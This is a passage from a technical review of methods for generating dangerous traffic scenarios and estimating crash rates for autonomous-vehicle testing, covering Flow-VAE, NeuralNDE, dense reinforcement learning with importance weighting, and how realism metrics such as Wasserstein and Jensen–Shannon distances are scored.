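The training data has three parts, all made up of 20-second clips from highways and cities. One part is about 10,000 ordinary recordings. Another is about 500 real dangerous scenes, such as abrupt cut-ins and hard braking, which Gong and colleagues mined from Waabi's driving logs. These dangerous scenes total less than three hours of driving, and a fifth of them are reserved for testing.

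The remaining 10,000 or so are simulated. A learned traffic model drives most of the vehicles, while one "hero" vehicle, controlled by rules based on the Intelligent Driver Model, either cuts in or brakes hard. Gong and colleagues discarded simulations that failed basic checks. They made several versions of the simulated data and got the best results by combining two: the one with the most dangerous manoeuvres and one whose braking and time-to-collision roughly matched the real scenes.

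None of the recordings contains a collision, so Flow-VAE learns what near misses look like but has no real examples of the last moments before a crash. What it learns to generate as dangerous driving also depends on the criteria used to search the logs.

### The held-out test

Gong and colleagues compared Flow-VAE with three other methods on the reserved real scenes: the autoencoder without a flow, an autoencoder trained only on dangerous scenes, and STRIVE, rerun on Flow-VAE's autoencoder. As in SaFeR's table, the mismatch columns give Jensen–Shannon divergences from the recordings.

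| Method | Near misses (%) | Vehicles colliding (%) | Median minimum time-to-collision (s) | Displacement error (m) | Speed mismatch | Acceleration mismatch | Jerk mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 22.9 | 0.7 | 2.93 | 5.71 | 0.245 | 0.101 | 0.017 |
| Dangerous scenes only | 31.2 | 0.8 | 3.78 | 7.32 | 0.278 | 0.136 | 0.019 |
| STRIVE | 30.2 | 7.0 | 1.89 | 7.22 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.013 |
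| Flow-VAE | 45.8 | 1.6 | 2.19 | 6.51 | 0.262 | 0.131 | 0.021 |

Flow-VAE produced the most near misses, and it beat STRIVE on collisions, speed, acceleration and displacement error, which is the distance between generated and recorded paths. STRIVE had the shortest time-to-collision and the closest match on jerk, where Flow-VAE came last. The plain autoencoder had the fewest collisions, the lowest displacement error and the best match on speed and acceleration. This makes sense because most vehicles in a dangerous scene aren't involved in the danger and are driving normally.

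The measures favour Flow-VAE over STRIVE. A near miss is a scene in which the time-to-collision between the ego vehicle and the vehicle in front falls below three seconds and, according to Gong and colleagues' project page, no collision occurs. STRIVE searches for collisions, so each one it finds counts against it twice, because the scene is scored as a collision and cannot be scored as a near miss. Measuring only to the vehicle in front also suits Flow-VAE, which was trained on cut-ins and hard braking, and could overlook a car approaching from the side.

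The collision column gives the average share of road users in a scene that collide, not the share of scenes with a crash. Suo and colleagues introduced this measure with TrafficSim. A crash between two cars in a scene with 20 road users scores 10 per cent. STRIVE's 7.0 per cent could therefore mean a two-car crash in 70 per cent of scenes if each has 20 vehicles, or in 35 per cent if each has ten.

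Nearly all the published near-miss rates are consistent with a test set of 96 scenes. If the set was that size, Flow-VAE produced 44 near misses and STRIVE 29. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, a 95 per cent interval for the difference in near-miss rates runs from about 2 to 29 percentage points. Flow-VAE's rate is probably higher, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The median times are harder to trust. A median of 2.93 seconds means that at least half of the plain autoencoder's scenes fell below the three-second threshold, yet only 22.9 per cent counted as near misses. Collisions could account for the rest only if more than a quarter of the scenes contained one. With 0.7 per cent of vehicles colliding, that would require about 77 vehicles per scene. The flows with and without labels also have the same median, 2.190 seconds, which may be a copying error. Outsiders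 cannot easily check these figures, because the dataset is in-house and neither the paper nor the project page offers the data or code.

Every test scene began from a recording that turned dangerous, so the table doesn't measure how often Flow-VAE can make an ordinary scene dangerous. Making ordinary scenes dangerous is Flow-VAE's stated purpose, and the paper supports it with examples. The table also gives no near-miss rate for the real recordings, so there is no target to compare 45.8 per cent with.

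The traffic model apparently also drives the ego vehicle in Flow-VAE's scenes. If so, a near miss is evidence that the scenario is solvable, because the simulated ego vehicle avoided a crash. But Gong and colleagues report no results for a planner in these scenes, so the paper doesn't show how often one would crash.

### Mixing real and simulated danger

In another experiment, Gong and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed and varied how often they trained the flow on a real dangerous scene instead of a simulated one.

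| Real scenes in the mix (%) | Near misses (%) | Vehicles colliding (%) | Displacement error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5 | 3.5 | 7.98 |
| 10 | 39.6 | 3.0 | 7.97 |
| 20 | 45.8 | 2.7 | 7.49 |
| 40 | 58.3 | 2.9 | 7.19 |
| 60 | 58.3 | 1.7 | 7.31 |
| 100 | 35.4 | 2.4 | 8.28 |

(The paper prints the collision figures as fractions under a percentage heading. The table converts them.)

Training on a mixture of real and simulated scenes worked better than training on either alone. The real scenes were apparently too few, and the simulated ones too artificial. Notably, the simulated scenes helped to reproduce real dangerous driving even though their cut-ins and braking were scripted. With about 400 real scenes left for training, a mixture that is 40 per cent real uses each real scene roughly 17 times as often as each simulated one.

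The best near-miss rate in this table, 58.3 per cent, is higher than the 45.8 per cent in the main comparison because it comes from a different model. The model in the main comparison has a displacement error of 6.51 metres, lower than any of the six in this table, so it isn't one of them. The 50.0 per cent quoted earlier comes from a third set-up, in which every scene received the label "very dangerous". Gong and colleagues do not say which labels they used in the main comparison. If each scene received the label computed from its own recording, Flow-VAE was given information about the outcome that STRIVE was not. That would also help to explain why Flow-VAE's displacement error was 6.51 metres in the main comparison but at least 8.3 metres when all scenes shared one label.

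The 58.3 per cent figure is also the highest of six results on the same small test set, so it would probably be lower on a new one. The main comparison is safer to quote.

### What a search gains by knowing its target

Flow-VAE has no planner in the loop, so it cannot search for a particular planner's weaknesses. Results from AdvSim suggest that this is a real loss. Wang and colleagues tested driving systems on scenes generated against other systems. One system collided in 8.5 per cent of ordinary scenes and 32.0 per cent of the scenes generated against it, but in only 6.8 to 14.0 per cent of those generated against three other systems. Some of these attacks were therefore no harder for it than ordinary traffic.

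Targeting a specific planner also matters when the scenes are used for training. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, attacked two camera-based planners, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, through copies of each planner's own decision network, then retrained each planner on 50 of the resulting scenes. Before retraining, DiffusionDrive had a collision rate of 37.5 per cent in a closed-loop test. Scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive cut this to 19.2 per cent, while scenes aimed at SparseDrive cut it only to 30.8 per cent, the same rate as scripted scenes with the same kind of escape path.

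The choice of scenes mattered less for SparseDrive, whose rate fell from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent with its own scenes and to 15.7 per cent with DiffusionDrive's. The two planners also had different weak points. The search found mostly cut-ins against DiffusionDrive, but it found cut-ins, head-on approaches and braking against SparseDrive.

Other results show that planners share many weaknesses. *Challenger* (2025) reports that a substantial portion of the scenes that defeated one driving model also defeated others, although one collision in several attempts counted as a defeat. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an attacker trained against one planner still scored at least 86 per cent on a measure of attributed responsibility against two new planners. But all three planners were diffusion models, which may have made the transfer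 easier.

Even hard braking, one of Flow-VAE's two scripted manoeuvres, can make current planners fail. Zeng and colleagues tested two learned planners in avoidable scenarios where the attacker brakes. Flow Planner failed in 58 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of the original scenes. Diffusion Planner failed in 15 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of the original scenes.

An earlier Waabi paper, *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), takes a middle course. The method trains a "teacher" to create scenes in which a "student" driver crashes but the teacher, in the student's place, does not. The teacher can then create difficult scenes for planners it has not trained with. Zhang and colleagues tested two such planners on more than 100 hand-designed dangerous highway scenarios, including cut-ins and hard braking. Neither planner collided after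 training on the teacher's scenes, compared with collision rates of 6.2 and 50.9 per cent after training on scenes from a conventional attack. One planner became very cautious, though, and covered 300 metres of ordinary highway where an expert planner covered 483.

Flow-VAE's narrow range of simulated danger may limit it more than the lack of a planner. A tester could run a planner through many of its scenes and keep those in which the planner fails, but this would find only failures caused by the kinds of danger in the data. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023) calls adequate coverage by hand-designed scenarios an open problem, and Flow-VAE's simulated danger covers only two manoeuvres. Adding more real scenes or crash footage could widen the range. Flow-VAE also keeps the starting positions it is given, and *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026)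 argues that methods that do this neglect dangers between vehicles that begin far apart.

A tester can search for one planner's weak point while using a prior trained on dangerous driving, because the general objective works with any prior. A prior trained on near misses should need less loosening for the attacker than Rempe and colleagues applied to STRIVE's prior. Gong and colleagues took a step in this direction by running STRIVE on an autoencoder whose training data included dangerous scenes, but they searched the general model's latent space rather than only the region the flow had learned to reach.

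## NeuralNDE and dense reinforcement learning: giving failures a probability

STRIVE's collision rate measures how well the attack works. We can't infer how often a planner would crash on the road from this rate or from the results of Safe-Sim, SaFeR and Flow-VAE. An engineer or regulator needs crashes per mile to compare a self-driving car with human drivers.

Researchers at the University of Michigan have tried to estimate the probability of a failure in two steps. They tuned NeuralNDE, a traffic model, until its vehicles crashed about as often as real ones. Dense reinforcement learning trains adversaries to cause crashes, then gives less weight to crashes that arose from less likely traffic. NeuralNDE could supply the natural probabilities for this weighting, though the published experiments used other traffic models.

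### One roundabout in Ann Arbor

In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) modelled a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Roadside sensors logged the position and heading of every vehicle 2.5 times a second and also captured crashes, which most public datasets lack. The researchers trained a second version on recordings from a roundabout in Aachen, Germany, but tested it only on ordinary driving.

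The core of NeuralNDE is a transformer that treats each vehicle as a token. It uses the last two seconds of all vehicles' motion to predict a normal distribution for each vehicle's next positions, then samples from it. During training, another network learns to distinguish simulated paths from recorded ones, and the transformer learns to generate paths that this network classifies as recorded. This helps stop small errors from building up into unrealistic behaviour, which matters because runs can last an hour.

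On its own, the transformer makes vehicles crash far too often, because real crashes are so rare that even a slight error in the predicted positions produces too many. Yan and colleagues therefore added two components.

When the next step would bring two vehicles into contact, the *safety mapping network* changes their motion just enough to prevent it. The network imitates a simple rule under which the vehicles repel each other along their headings. The *conflict critic* identifies the type of crash about to happen and, with a probability specific to that type, skips the correction and lets the crash happen.

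Yan and colleagues set these acceptance probabilities in two stages. They began with one value for all types, ran the simulation, multiplied the value by the recorded crash rate divided by the simulated one, and repeated this until the rates agreed. They then adjusted the common value p for each crash type j:

pⱼ = p × (recorded share of type j) / (simulated share of type j).

If an acceptance probability of 0.1 gives ten times too many crashes, the next run uses 0.01. If angle crashes then make up half of the simulated crashes but only a quarter of the recorded ones, their acceptance probability falls to 0.005, and the probabilities for under-represented types rise.

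After tuning, the simulation produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km over about 15,000 simulated hours, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types closely matched the mix in police reports from 2016 to 2020. The simulated crashes included an angle crash in which an entering car failed to yield, a sideswipe between two cars circulating side by side, and a rear-end collision with a car waiting to enter.

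### What a matching crash rate is worth

The crash rate and crash types were both targets of the tuning, so agreement on them shows that the tuning worked but is weak evidence of realism. A much cruder traffic model could reach the same numbers with the same two components if it produced enough crashes of each type to choose from.

*CrashSim* has a similar problem. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) cites CrashSim's close match to the real distribution of crash types as evidence of realism, but CrashSim also uses that distribution as a prior.

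The measures that Yan and colleagues did not tune directly are more informative. NeuralNDE closely reproduced crash severity and the distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart. It also matched the recorded *post-encroachment times*, the intervals between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

Even these distributions could hide unrealistic behavior. The safety mapping network cuts the crash rate by several orders of magnitude, so for every crash that remains in the simulation, the network probably turns hundreds of others into last-moment escapes. The vehicles make these escapes by following an artificial rule rather than by imitating drivers. Such escapes are too rare to change the overall distributions much, but a planner under test could still encounter them.

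Planners also fail in situations that people handle easily, and human crash records contain little information about how often those situations arise. For estimating that frequency, how closely a traffic model matches ordinary driving and near misses matters more than how closely it matches crashes.

A stronger test would tune the model at one site and predict the crash rate at another without using the second site's crash records. Yan and colleagues compared the model's crashes with real data only in Ann Arbor. They also joined a roundabout and an intersection into a small road network, but there they used traffic from SUMO, a rule-based simulator, in place of real data.

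### Adversaries trained on critical moments

Testing at a realistic crash rate is slow. Even at the Ann Arbor roundabout, vehicles cover about 8,000 km between crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues raise the rate by making one nearby vehicle drive more dangerously at selected moments.

The surrounding vehicles normally follow a traffic model fitted to driving data from Michigan. Every tenth of a second, a formula estimates which of them is most likely to cause a crash within about a second. That vehicle becomes the adversary, and the formula also selects its dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network then sets only the probability of this manoeuvre. The other vehicles keep following the traffic model.

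Feng and colleagues train the network with a "dense" form of reinforcement learning, designed to overcome the noise problem that Liu and Feng describe. It discards every time step when the other vehicles' choices don't affect the chance of a crash, and links the remaining steps. In a trial where the only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The dense version learned to cause more crashes, while the ordinary version made no progress.

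To estimate a crash rate, Feng and colleagues use a different reward, which is highest when the estimate has the least variance. The adversary is therefore not rewarded for causing crashes that contribute little to the estimate.

### Importance weighting

Crashes are now far too common, so Feng and colleagues weight each one by its natural probability divided by its probability in the test. O'Kelly and colleagues had reweighted their simulated drives in the same way in 2018. Let x be everything that happens in one test drive, P(x) its probability in natural traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Let C(x) be 1 if the ego vehicle crashes and 0 if it does not. After n drives, the estimated probability of a crash is

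P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ W(xᵢ) C(xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x)/q(x) = Πₖ P(uₖ | sₖ)/q(uₖ | sₖ).

Here uₖ is the surrounding vehicles' manoeuvres at time step k, and sₖ is the state of the traffic. The method works because q cancels in the expected value of each term, Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · C(x), which leaves Σ P(x) C(x), the natural crash probability. The ratio is 1 at any step where the vehicles drive naturally, so only the altered steps change the weight.

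Suppose a neighbouring car makes a hard cut-in once in 10,000 natural drives, and the ego vehicle crashes in a fifth of these cut-ins and at no other time. The true crash probability per drive is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000. A tester then makes the cut-in happen in half of all drives, so 1,000 drives produce about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the cut-in's natural probability divided by its probability in the test, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is therefore 100 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 2 in 100,000. Producing 100 crashes in natural traffic would take about five million drives.

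In one of the highway experiments, the ego vehicle crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 drives with trained adversaries, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million in natural traffic. The crashes with adversaries therefore had an average weight of about 0.00005. The table shows how many drives Feng and colleagues needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained adversaries | Speed-up |
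|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Mcity urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the last two rows, a real car drove on an empty track while its software received simulated traffic. These speed-ups are not comparable with the others because Feng and colleagues used a simpler traffic model for the track tests. With the original models, they expected the method to reduce the number of laps needed from ten million to about 10,000, which was still too many for an academic group. A speed-up of about a thousand is therefore a better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic.

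### Failures with zero probability

The weighted estimate is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero for every drive that could happen naturally and end in a crash. Suppose the car ahead in the cut-in example also makes an emergency stop once in 50,000 drives, and the ego vehicle hits it half the time. This adds 1 in 100,000 to the true crash probability, for a total of 3 in 100,000. If the test never includes an emergency stop, the estimate stays at 2 in 100,000, and running more drives only narrows the confidence interval around that wrong value.

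If the natural traffic model includes the stop but the test leaves it out, a long enough natural simulation will expose the error. Feng and colleagues ran this check with 234 million natural drives, and the two estimates agreed. Those drives would have contained only about 37 crashes, so the check could miss a discrepancy smaller than about 30 per cent.

A test probability can also be above zero but too small. In one version of the method, the adversary learned from drives generated by its own current behaviour. It could try a dangerous manoeuvre too rarely to learn its effect, and the estimated crash rate came out too low. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training drives with a fixed rule that tries the dangerous manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time. They also kept the trained network's probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent.

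A manoeuvre missing from the natural model is a harder problem, because neither simulation contains it. Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the estimate has the same expected value as one from their simulated natural traffic, so it may still differ from the rate on real roads. In their highway experiments, no surrounding vehicle can brake harder than 4 m/s², though Greibe's ordinary drivers averaged 7.4 m/s² in test stops. The estimate therefore omits crashes that happen only when the car ahead brakes harder than the limit.

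An earlier experiment shows how misleading this can be. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) describes five million drives with the same driving software in two kinds of simulated traffic. The software never crashed in SUMO's standard traffic, which its designers made crash-free, but it crashed 276 times in traffic fitted to recorded driving.

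The condition on q also rules out weighting SaFeR's results to get a crash rate. SaFeR's attacker always takes the best-scoring of its 20 moves, so every other move has a test probability of zero.

### Are the natural probabilities right?

Even when nothing is missing, an error in P throws the estimate off by the same factor. If P for the hard cut-in is once in 10,000 drives but it really happens once in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low.

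Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, argue that normal distributions make this kind of error. They predicted vehicles' accelerations 0.2 seconds ahead and studied how far the real values strayed from the predictions. Deviations of more than five standard deviations were, on average, about 70,000 times as common as a normal distribution implies. Chen and colleagues fitted a distribution with heavier tails, in which the probability of a deviation larger than σ is

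(1 + |σ|/a)^(1/k), with a > 0 and k < 0.

The probability under the heavy-tailed distribution falls much more slowly than under a normal distribution as σ grows. In simulated highway traffic, the normal distribution produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles, while the heavy-tailed one produced 3.1 crashes per million miles, close to the benchmark of about 2.

The evidence on tails is strong because it comes from recordings in several countries. The crash rate is less convincing. The published test statistic implies that it is based on about four crashes in 1.3 million miles, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.9 to 8 crashes per million miles. The simulation also copied German highways, but its crash rate was compared with a US benchmark.

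NeuralNDE produced too many crashes, and its acceptance probabilities could only lower the rate, since they accept only some of those crashes. Chen and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that NeuralNDE, which uses normal distributions, needed them to make up for too few crashes. Still, the two studies together show that a model can fit ordinary driving well and produce far too many or far too few crashes.

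Yan and colleagues also note that people may drive differently around a self-driving car. If drivers cut in more often on a car they expect to yield, cut-in probabilities learned from traffic among human drivers will be too low.

### From a roundabout to a test town

Later work from the same group covers larger road networks and models the causes of crashes. In *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an open-source simulator, each kind of dangerous behaviour has a trigger, an action and a probability. For example, a car that is less than 20 metres behind another and at least 5 m/s faster may fail to respond and run into it.

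Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, model human error as inattention. Each driver may ignore one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to a dangerous cut-in or a collision in a roundabout. The researchers then scale the probability of each error i by a factor Iᵢ, chosen to minimise

Σₖ |Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ − Rₖ|.

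Here Rₖ is the recorded frequency of crash type k, and Aₖᵢ is the contribution of error i to that type. They limit each factor to between 0.5 and 2, run the simulation again and repeat. This approach is more believable than NeuralNDE's conflict critic because each crash results from an earlier mistake. But it is still tuned to the recorded frequencies, so matching them is again weak evidence.

Their adversaries do not use a trained network. The test favours manoeuvres whose natural probability multiplied by their estimated crash probability is high. The crash estimate comes from a model of a human driver, not the car under test, so the test could miss failures peculiar to the car. If that model would never crash in response to a manoeuvre, the product is zero, and the test includes the manoeuvre only if it also samples from natural driving. The text describes such a mixture, but the printed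 formula omits the natural part, presumably by mistake.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test town. Human-driven traffic in the simulation crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the simulation is faithful, but the comparison is questionable because Mcity has six signalled intersections and three roundabouts on a small site, while the Michigan figure is not specific to such a layout. At the Ann Arbor roundabout, the recorded rate was equivalent to about 195 crashes per million miles, or 65 times the Michigan figure. The simulated crash rate may therefore be too low for Mcity's roads.

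In this traffic, the open-source driving software Autoware crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues gave it the true positions of other road users, so the result excludes perception errors. The ratio depends on the human crash rate used as the benchmark, and retuning the traffic to match a higher rate would probably make Autoware crash more often too. Importance weighting was also less necessary than it would be for a safer car, because at one crash per 330 miles, plain simulation would reach 30 per cent precision in about 10,000 miles.

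The tests also uncovered faults that engineers could fix, and finding them did not depend on having the right crash rate. When another vehicle edged into a roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. Its developers corrected this after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also stopped in an intersection for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic signals.

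## How realism is scored, and what the scores miss

Yan and colleagues needed several years of crash records to tune NeuralNDE's crash rate. Most researchers who generate attacks have no such records for the roads they simulate, so they support claims of realism with scores that don't require them. These scores measure different things, so an attack can do well on one and badly on another.

### Likelihood under the attack's own prior

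The score that takes the least compute is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x | s), of the generated motion x in scene s under the learned traffic prior. The attack has often computed it already, but scoring with the same prior can hide that prior's errors. If the prior assigns too high a probability to some odd manoeuvre, the search will tend to choose that manoeuvre, and the likelihood will then look good. STRIVE's large advantage in likelihood over its Bicycle baseline is therefore weak evidence of greater realism.

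Cui and colleagues treat any move among SaFeR's 20 most probable as guaranteed to be realistic. The same argument would apply to the top 50, yet when attackers could choose from 50 moves, their speeds matched the recordings much less closely. It would be fairer to measure likelihood with a second model that was trained on other recordings and not used in the attack.

Even with a perfect prior, the best score is not the lowest one. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution over latent vectors of 32 numbers, the length STRIVE uses. Then

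−log p(z) = ‖z‖²/2 + constant,

which is lowest at z = 0. But vectors drawn from this distribution have an average ‖z‖² of 32, so ordinary driving scores about 16 above the minimum, and 95 per cent of it scores between 9 and 25 above. A trajectory at the minimum is blander than almost anything a real driver does. A tester should therefore check whether an attack scores within the range of real driving.

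### Distance to a recorded path

Another approach is to look for the recorded path most like the generated one. With rⱼ for the j-th recorded path and T for the number of time steps, a simple version is

D(x) = minⱼ (1/T) Σₜ ‖xₜ − rⱼₜ‖.

Rempe and colleagues used a score of this kind to compare STRIVE with Bicycle. The score does not depend on the prior's probabilities, but it penalises novelty. A parked car that pulls out into traffic scores badly if the dataset contains no such car, however common the manoeuvre is in cities. An exact copy of a recorded path gets the best possible score, zero, even if the original turn led into a side street and the copied one hits a wall.

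Displacement error is stricter still, since it compares the generated path with what happened next in the same scene. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) object that the recording contains only one of several realistic actions, the same objection nuPlan's makers raised to open-loop scoring. Displacement error also ranks models differently from their own score, which rewards a good spread of possible futures. In their 2023 competition, MVTE won with an average error of 3.9 metres, even though MTR+++ had an average error of 2.1 metres. Displacement error makes even less sense for an attack, because the attacker is supposed to depart from the recording.

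### Comparing histograms

Most of the studies of diffusion attacks compare the overall distribution of speeds or accelerations instead of individual paths. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far one set of values would have to move to become the other. For two sets of n values, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorDrive*, give the formula

W = (1/n) Σᵢ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|,

where x₍ᵢ₎ and y₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest recorded and generated values. Suppose a recorded car brakes at 0, 0, 1 and 1 m/s² in four successive time steps, and a generated car brakes at 0, 0, 1 and 3 m/s². The first three pairs match and the last differs by 2, so the distance is 2/4 = 0.5.

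The formula sorts the values first, so their order has no effect. A generated car that brakes at 3, 0, 1 and 0 m/s² also scores 0.5, although it brakes hard, releases the brake and then brakes again. The distance would also be 0.5 whether the hard braking happened on an empty road or just in front of the ego vehicle, because the formula doesn't include the surroundings.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which Cui and colleagues use for SaFeR, compares the heights of two histograms. If p and q are the shares of recorded and generated values in each bin, and m is their average, it is

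JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

The divergence runs from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms that do not overlap. With one bin for each value, the braking example gives about 0.16. If the generated car brakes at 30 m/s² instead of 3, which no ordinary car can do, the divergence is still 0.16, because one value in four still falls in a bin with no recorded values. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, rises from 0.5 to 7.25. The divergence also depends on the choice of bins, and a single wide bin would hide every difference.

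### Safe-Sim's ablation

Chang and colleagues calculate Safe-Sim's realism distance by averaging the Wasserstein distances for forward acceleration, lateral acceleration and jerk. Their experiment removing parts of the method shows how little one can learn from this number. The regularising terms in the table are J_route, which keeps vehicles near their routes, and J_Gauss, which keeps them apart.

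| Version of Safe-Sim | Collisions (%) | Attackers leaving the road (%) | Realism distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and regularising terms | 23.9 | 13.8 | 0.58 |
| The same, with partial diffusion | 29.0 | 14.6 | 0.57 |
| Attack terms only | 53.5 | 23.1 | 0.58 |

Without the regularising terms, the collision rate more than doubled and far more attackers left the road, but the realism distance stayed at 0.58. The distance does not use the map or the gaps between vehicles, so a car driving onto the pavement at an ordinary acceleration need not raise it.

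The realism score covers every vehicle except the ego vehicle, which dilutes the attacker's behaviour. If one vehicle in 20 is the attacker and it always accelerates 2 m/s² harder than it should, this adds at most 2/20 = 0.1 to a Wasserstein distance over all these vehicles. Scoring the attacker separately would avoid this dilution.

The realism distance responds slightly to the strength of the attack. When Chang and colleagues raised the weight of the time-to-collision term, which made collisions more common, the distance rose from 0.76 to 0.81. The dataset can matter more than the attack, so a distance measured on one dataset is a poor guide to the distance on another. Safe-Sim's model was trained only on nuScenes, where its distance was 0.38 in the comparison with STRIVE. On nuPlan its distance was 0.27, although the attackers hit the ego vehicle in 80 per cent of scenes.

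Montali and colleagues found that Wasserstein distances over a whole dataset had limited sensitivity. In the RCG paper, Stoler and colleagues measured the distance for yaw, the direction a vehicle points, and found 0.134 for unaltered scenes and 0.135 to 0.138 under five different attacks. An unaltered path should score zero against itself, so most of this distance must come from something other than the attacks, such as the choice of reference paths. Acceleration separated the attacks much better, with distances of 0.032 for unaltered scenes and 0.117 to 0.617 under attack. Stoler and colleagues call these distances a rough proxy for realism and say that they overlook the quality of interactions.

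### Why weak attacks look realistic

An attack that fails often looks like ordinary driving, so a weak method can get a good realism score. Jiang and colleagues compared AnchorDrive with LD-Scene, another attack that combines a language model with diffusion, on recordings of motorway traffic. LD-Scene had the better Wasserstein distance, at 0.72 against 1.15, but its attackers hit the ego vehicle in only 69 per cent of scenes, compared with 86 per cent for AnchorDrive. The two vehicles also left the road more often with LD-Scene, at 6 per cent against 2 per cent. In SaFeR, the shortest list of moves also produced the fewest collisions and the closest match to recorded speeds.

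Rempe and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing STRIVE and Bicycle only in scenes where both caused a collision. A tester could also compare methods at settings that give them equal collision rates.

Another problem with Jiang and colleagues' score is that it averages a distance in metres per second with one in metres per second squared. Motorway speeds vary far more than accelerations, so the speed distance probably dominates the average. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour would multiply that distance by 3.6 and could change the ranking.

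### Putting the surroundings back

One way to include other vehicles in the comparison is to add a histogram of the gaps between them. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports Jensen–Shannon divergences for speed, angular speed and the distance to the nearest road user. But separate histograms can still miss dangerous combinations of these values, such as high speed with a small gap.

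Suppose a recorded driver brakes hard half the time, always with a clear road behind, and gently the other half, always with a car close behind. A generated driver does the opposite, braking hard only when a car is close behind. Both drivers brake hard half the time and have a car close behind half the time, so their separate histograms for braking and for gaps match perfectly. Their joint histograms, which count each combination of braking and gap, would not overlap, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them would be 1.

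Joint histograms need a lot of data. Ten bins for braking and ten for the gap make 100 combinations, and adding ten bins for the other car's speed makes 1,000. The combinations that matter most to a tester also have the fewest recorded examples.

### Human and language-model judges

People can notice an absurd manoeuvre that would not show up in any histogram. A fair test would show raters recorded and generated near misses in random order and measure how often they could tell which was which. If the recorded clips all showed ordinary driving, raters could pick out the generated ones just by looking for danger.

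Human ratings also depend on what the raters are asked. Montali and colleagues observe that avoiding collisions fits human preferences but leaves out part of real driving, such as distracted drivers and close calls. Raters asked which traffic they prefer may therefore favor a model whose simulated drivers are too polite. Raters would also struggle to judge acceleration by watching rectangles move across a map.

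While AnchorDrive generates a scenario, one language model plans the ego vehicle's and attacker's accelerations, and another checks whether the plan advances the requested collision, stays on the road, avoids bystanders and keeps the accelerations feasible. If the plan fails, the reasons are fed back to the first model, which produces a new plan. Adding this check cut collisions with bystanders from 15 to 6 per cent and raised the share of scenarios that matched the request from 72 to 85 per cent.

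These gains are in following rules and instructions, which does not guarantee that the plans resemble human driving. Jiang and colleagues report that the approved plans still contained abrupt changes in speed and acceleration, and that their statistics differed markedly from those of the recordings. They therefore use a diffusion model to redraw the paths afterwards.

### How the Waymo challenge scores traffic

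The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public benchmark for models of ordinary traffic. A model receives a map and about one second of recorded motion, then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. It has to simulate every road user present at the start, up to 128, including the self-driving car that made the recording. The benchmark then uses the 32 simulations to estimate how likely the model was to produce the recorded future.

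Calculating the probability of a whole scene directly would be impractical, and many models can generate futures without being able to say how likely they are. Montali and colleagues instead break each future down into simple features, such as speed. They build a histogram of each feature from the 32 futures and look up the recorded values in it. If q(fₜ) is the probability of the recorded value at time step t, the score for that feature is

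m = exp((1/T) Σₜ log q(fₜ)).

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. Collision is a yes-or-no feature, so if a car collides in 4 of the 32 futures but not in the recording, its collision score is 28/32, or 0.875, before any smoothing of the histogram.

Montali and colleagues ignore the order of the time steps, so a simulated car can brake a little earlier or later than the real one without losing points. As a result, even a perfect copy of the recording can score less than 1. Suppose a car accelerates steadily and spends a tenth of its time in each of ten speed bins. Every recorded speed then has a probability of 0.1, so 32 perfect copies score 0.1 for speed, while copies of a parked car score 1.

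Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists the ten features in the 2025 version of the score:

| Group | Features | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | Speed, acceleration, angular speed, angular acceleration | 20 |
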